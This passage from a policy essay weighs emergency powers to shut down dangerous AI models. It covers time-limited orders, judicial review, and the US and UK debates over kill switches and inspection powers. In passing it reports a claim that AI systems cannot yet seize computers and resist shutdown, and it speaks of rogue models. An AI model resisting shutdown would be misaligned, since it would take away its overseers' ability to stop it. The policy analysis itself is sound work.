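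| Anthropic's draft | Yes | Yes, a judge blocks the release | Not announced | None announced |

The last three could improve once their full texts appear. The most useful addition to any of them would be an expiry date for each order, rather than for the law behind it. For example, a permanent law could let officials stop a model for 14 days and require them to convince a judge before extending the order. This would avoid the constitutional problem in *Chadha* and would not depend on Congress finding time to vote. Slower measures such as identity checks need longer terms, perhaps two years, with a separate vote on each.

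### Before the disaster or after it?

The case for legislating early is that legislators can include limits they would leave out if they were frightened. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Lieu argues the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Without a suitable power, officials tend to use whatever ill-suited one they have, like the export rule about foreigners that cut off all of Fable's users in June.

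The case against is that officials will use whatever powers they have. A department with a shutdown power may use it in a moderate crisis that ordinary law could handle, and each use makes the next seem more normal. Consistent with this, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that rights suffered more after natural disasters where emergencies were easier to declare. Some people also think the power is pointless. Giella reports that Bill Gates, who would prefer mandatory monitoring, told NBC that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown. In September the Senate blocked a Republican bill that would have required AI developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism.

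Britain's government rejected a last-resort power that month. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee disagreed in November, and its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI law.

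Yet on October 19 the same government proposed a different power, at the last main stage for amending the cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith objects that Parliament had about a day to examine it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose more mildly, as learning how AI-related incidents happen and preventing more of them, and notes that industry consultation and further legislation would follow. A power to inspect may well be more useful than a power to shut AI down, but people notice it much less, and legislating in calm times does not guarantee careful scrutiny.

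It seems better to pass a narrow power early, if the same law sets its limits. Congress could still override those limits after an attack, but it would be under less pressure to improvise if officials could already stop a dangerous model for two weeks. An open-ended power passed early would be the worst choice, because officials could use it in smaller crises and it would have no end date when a large one came.

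Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends, and that he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. In late November the bill was still in committee, where a majority of members could add an expiry date.
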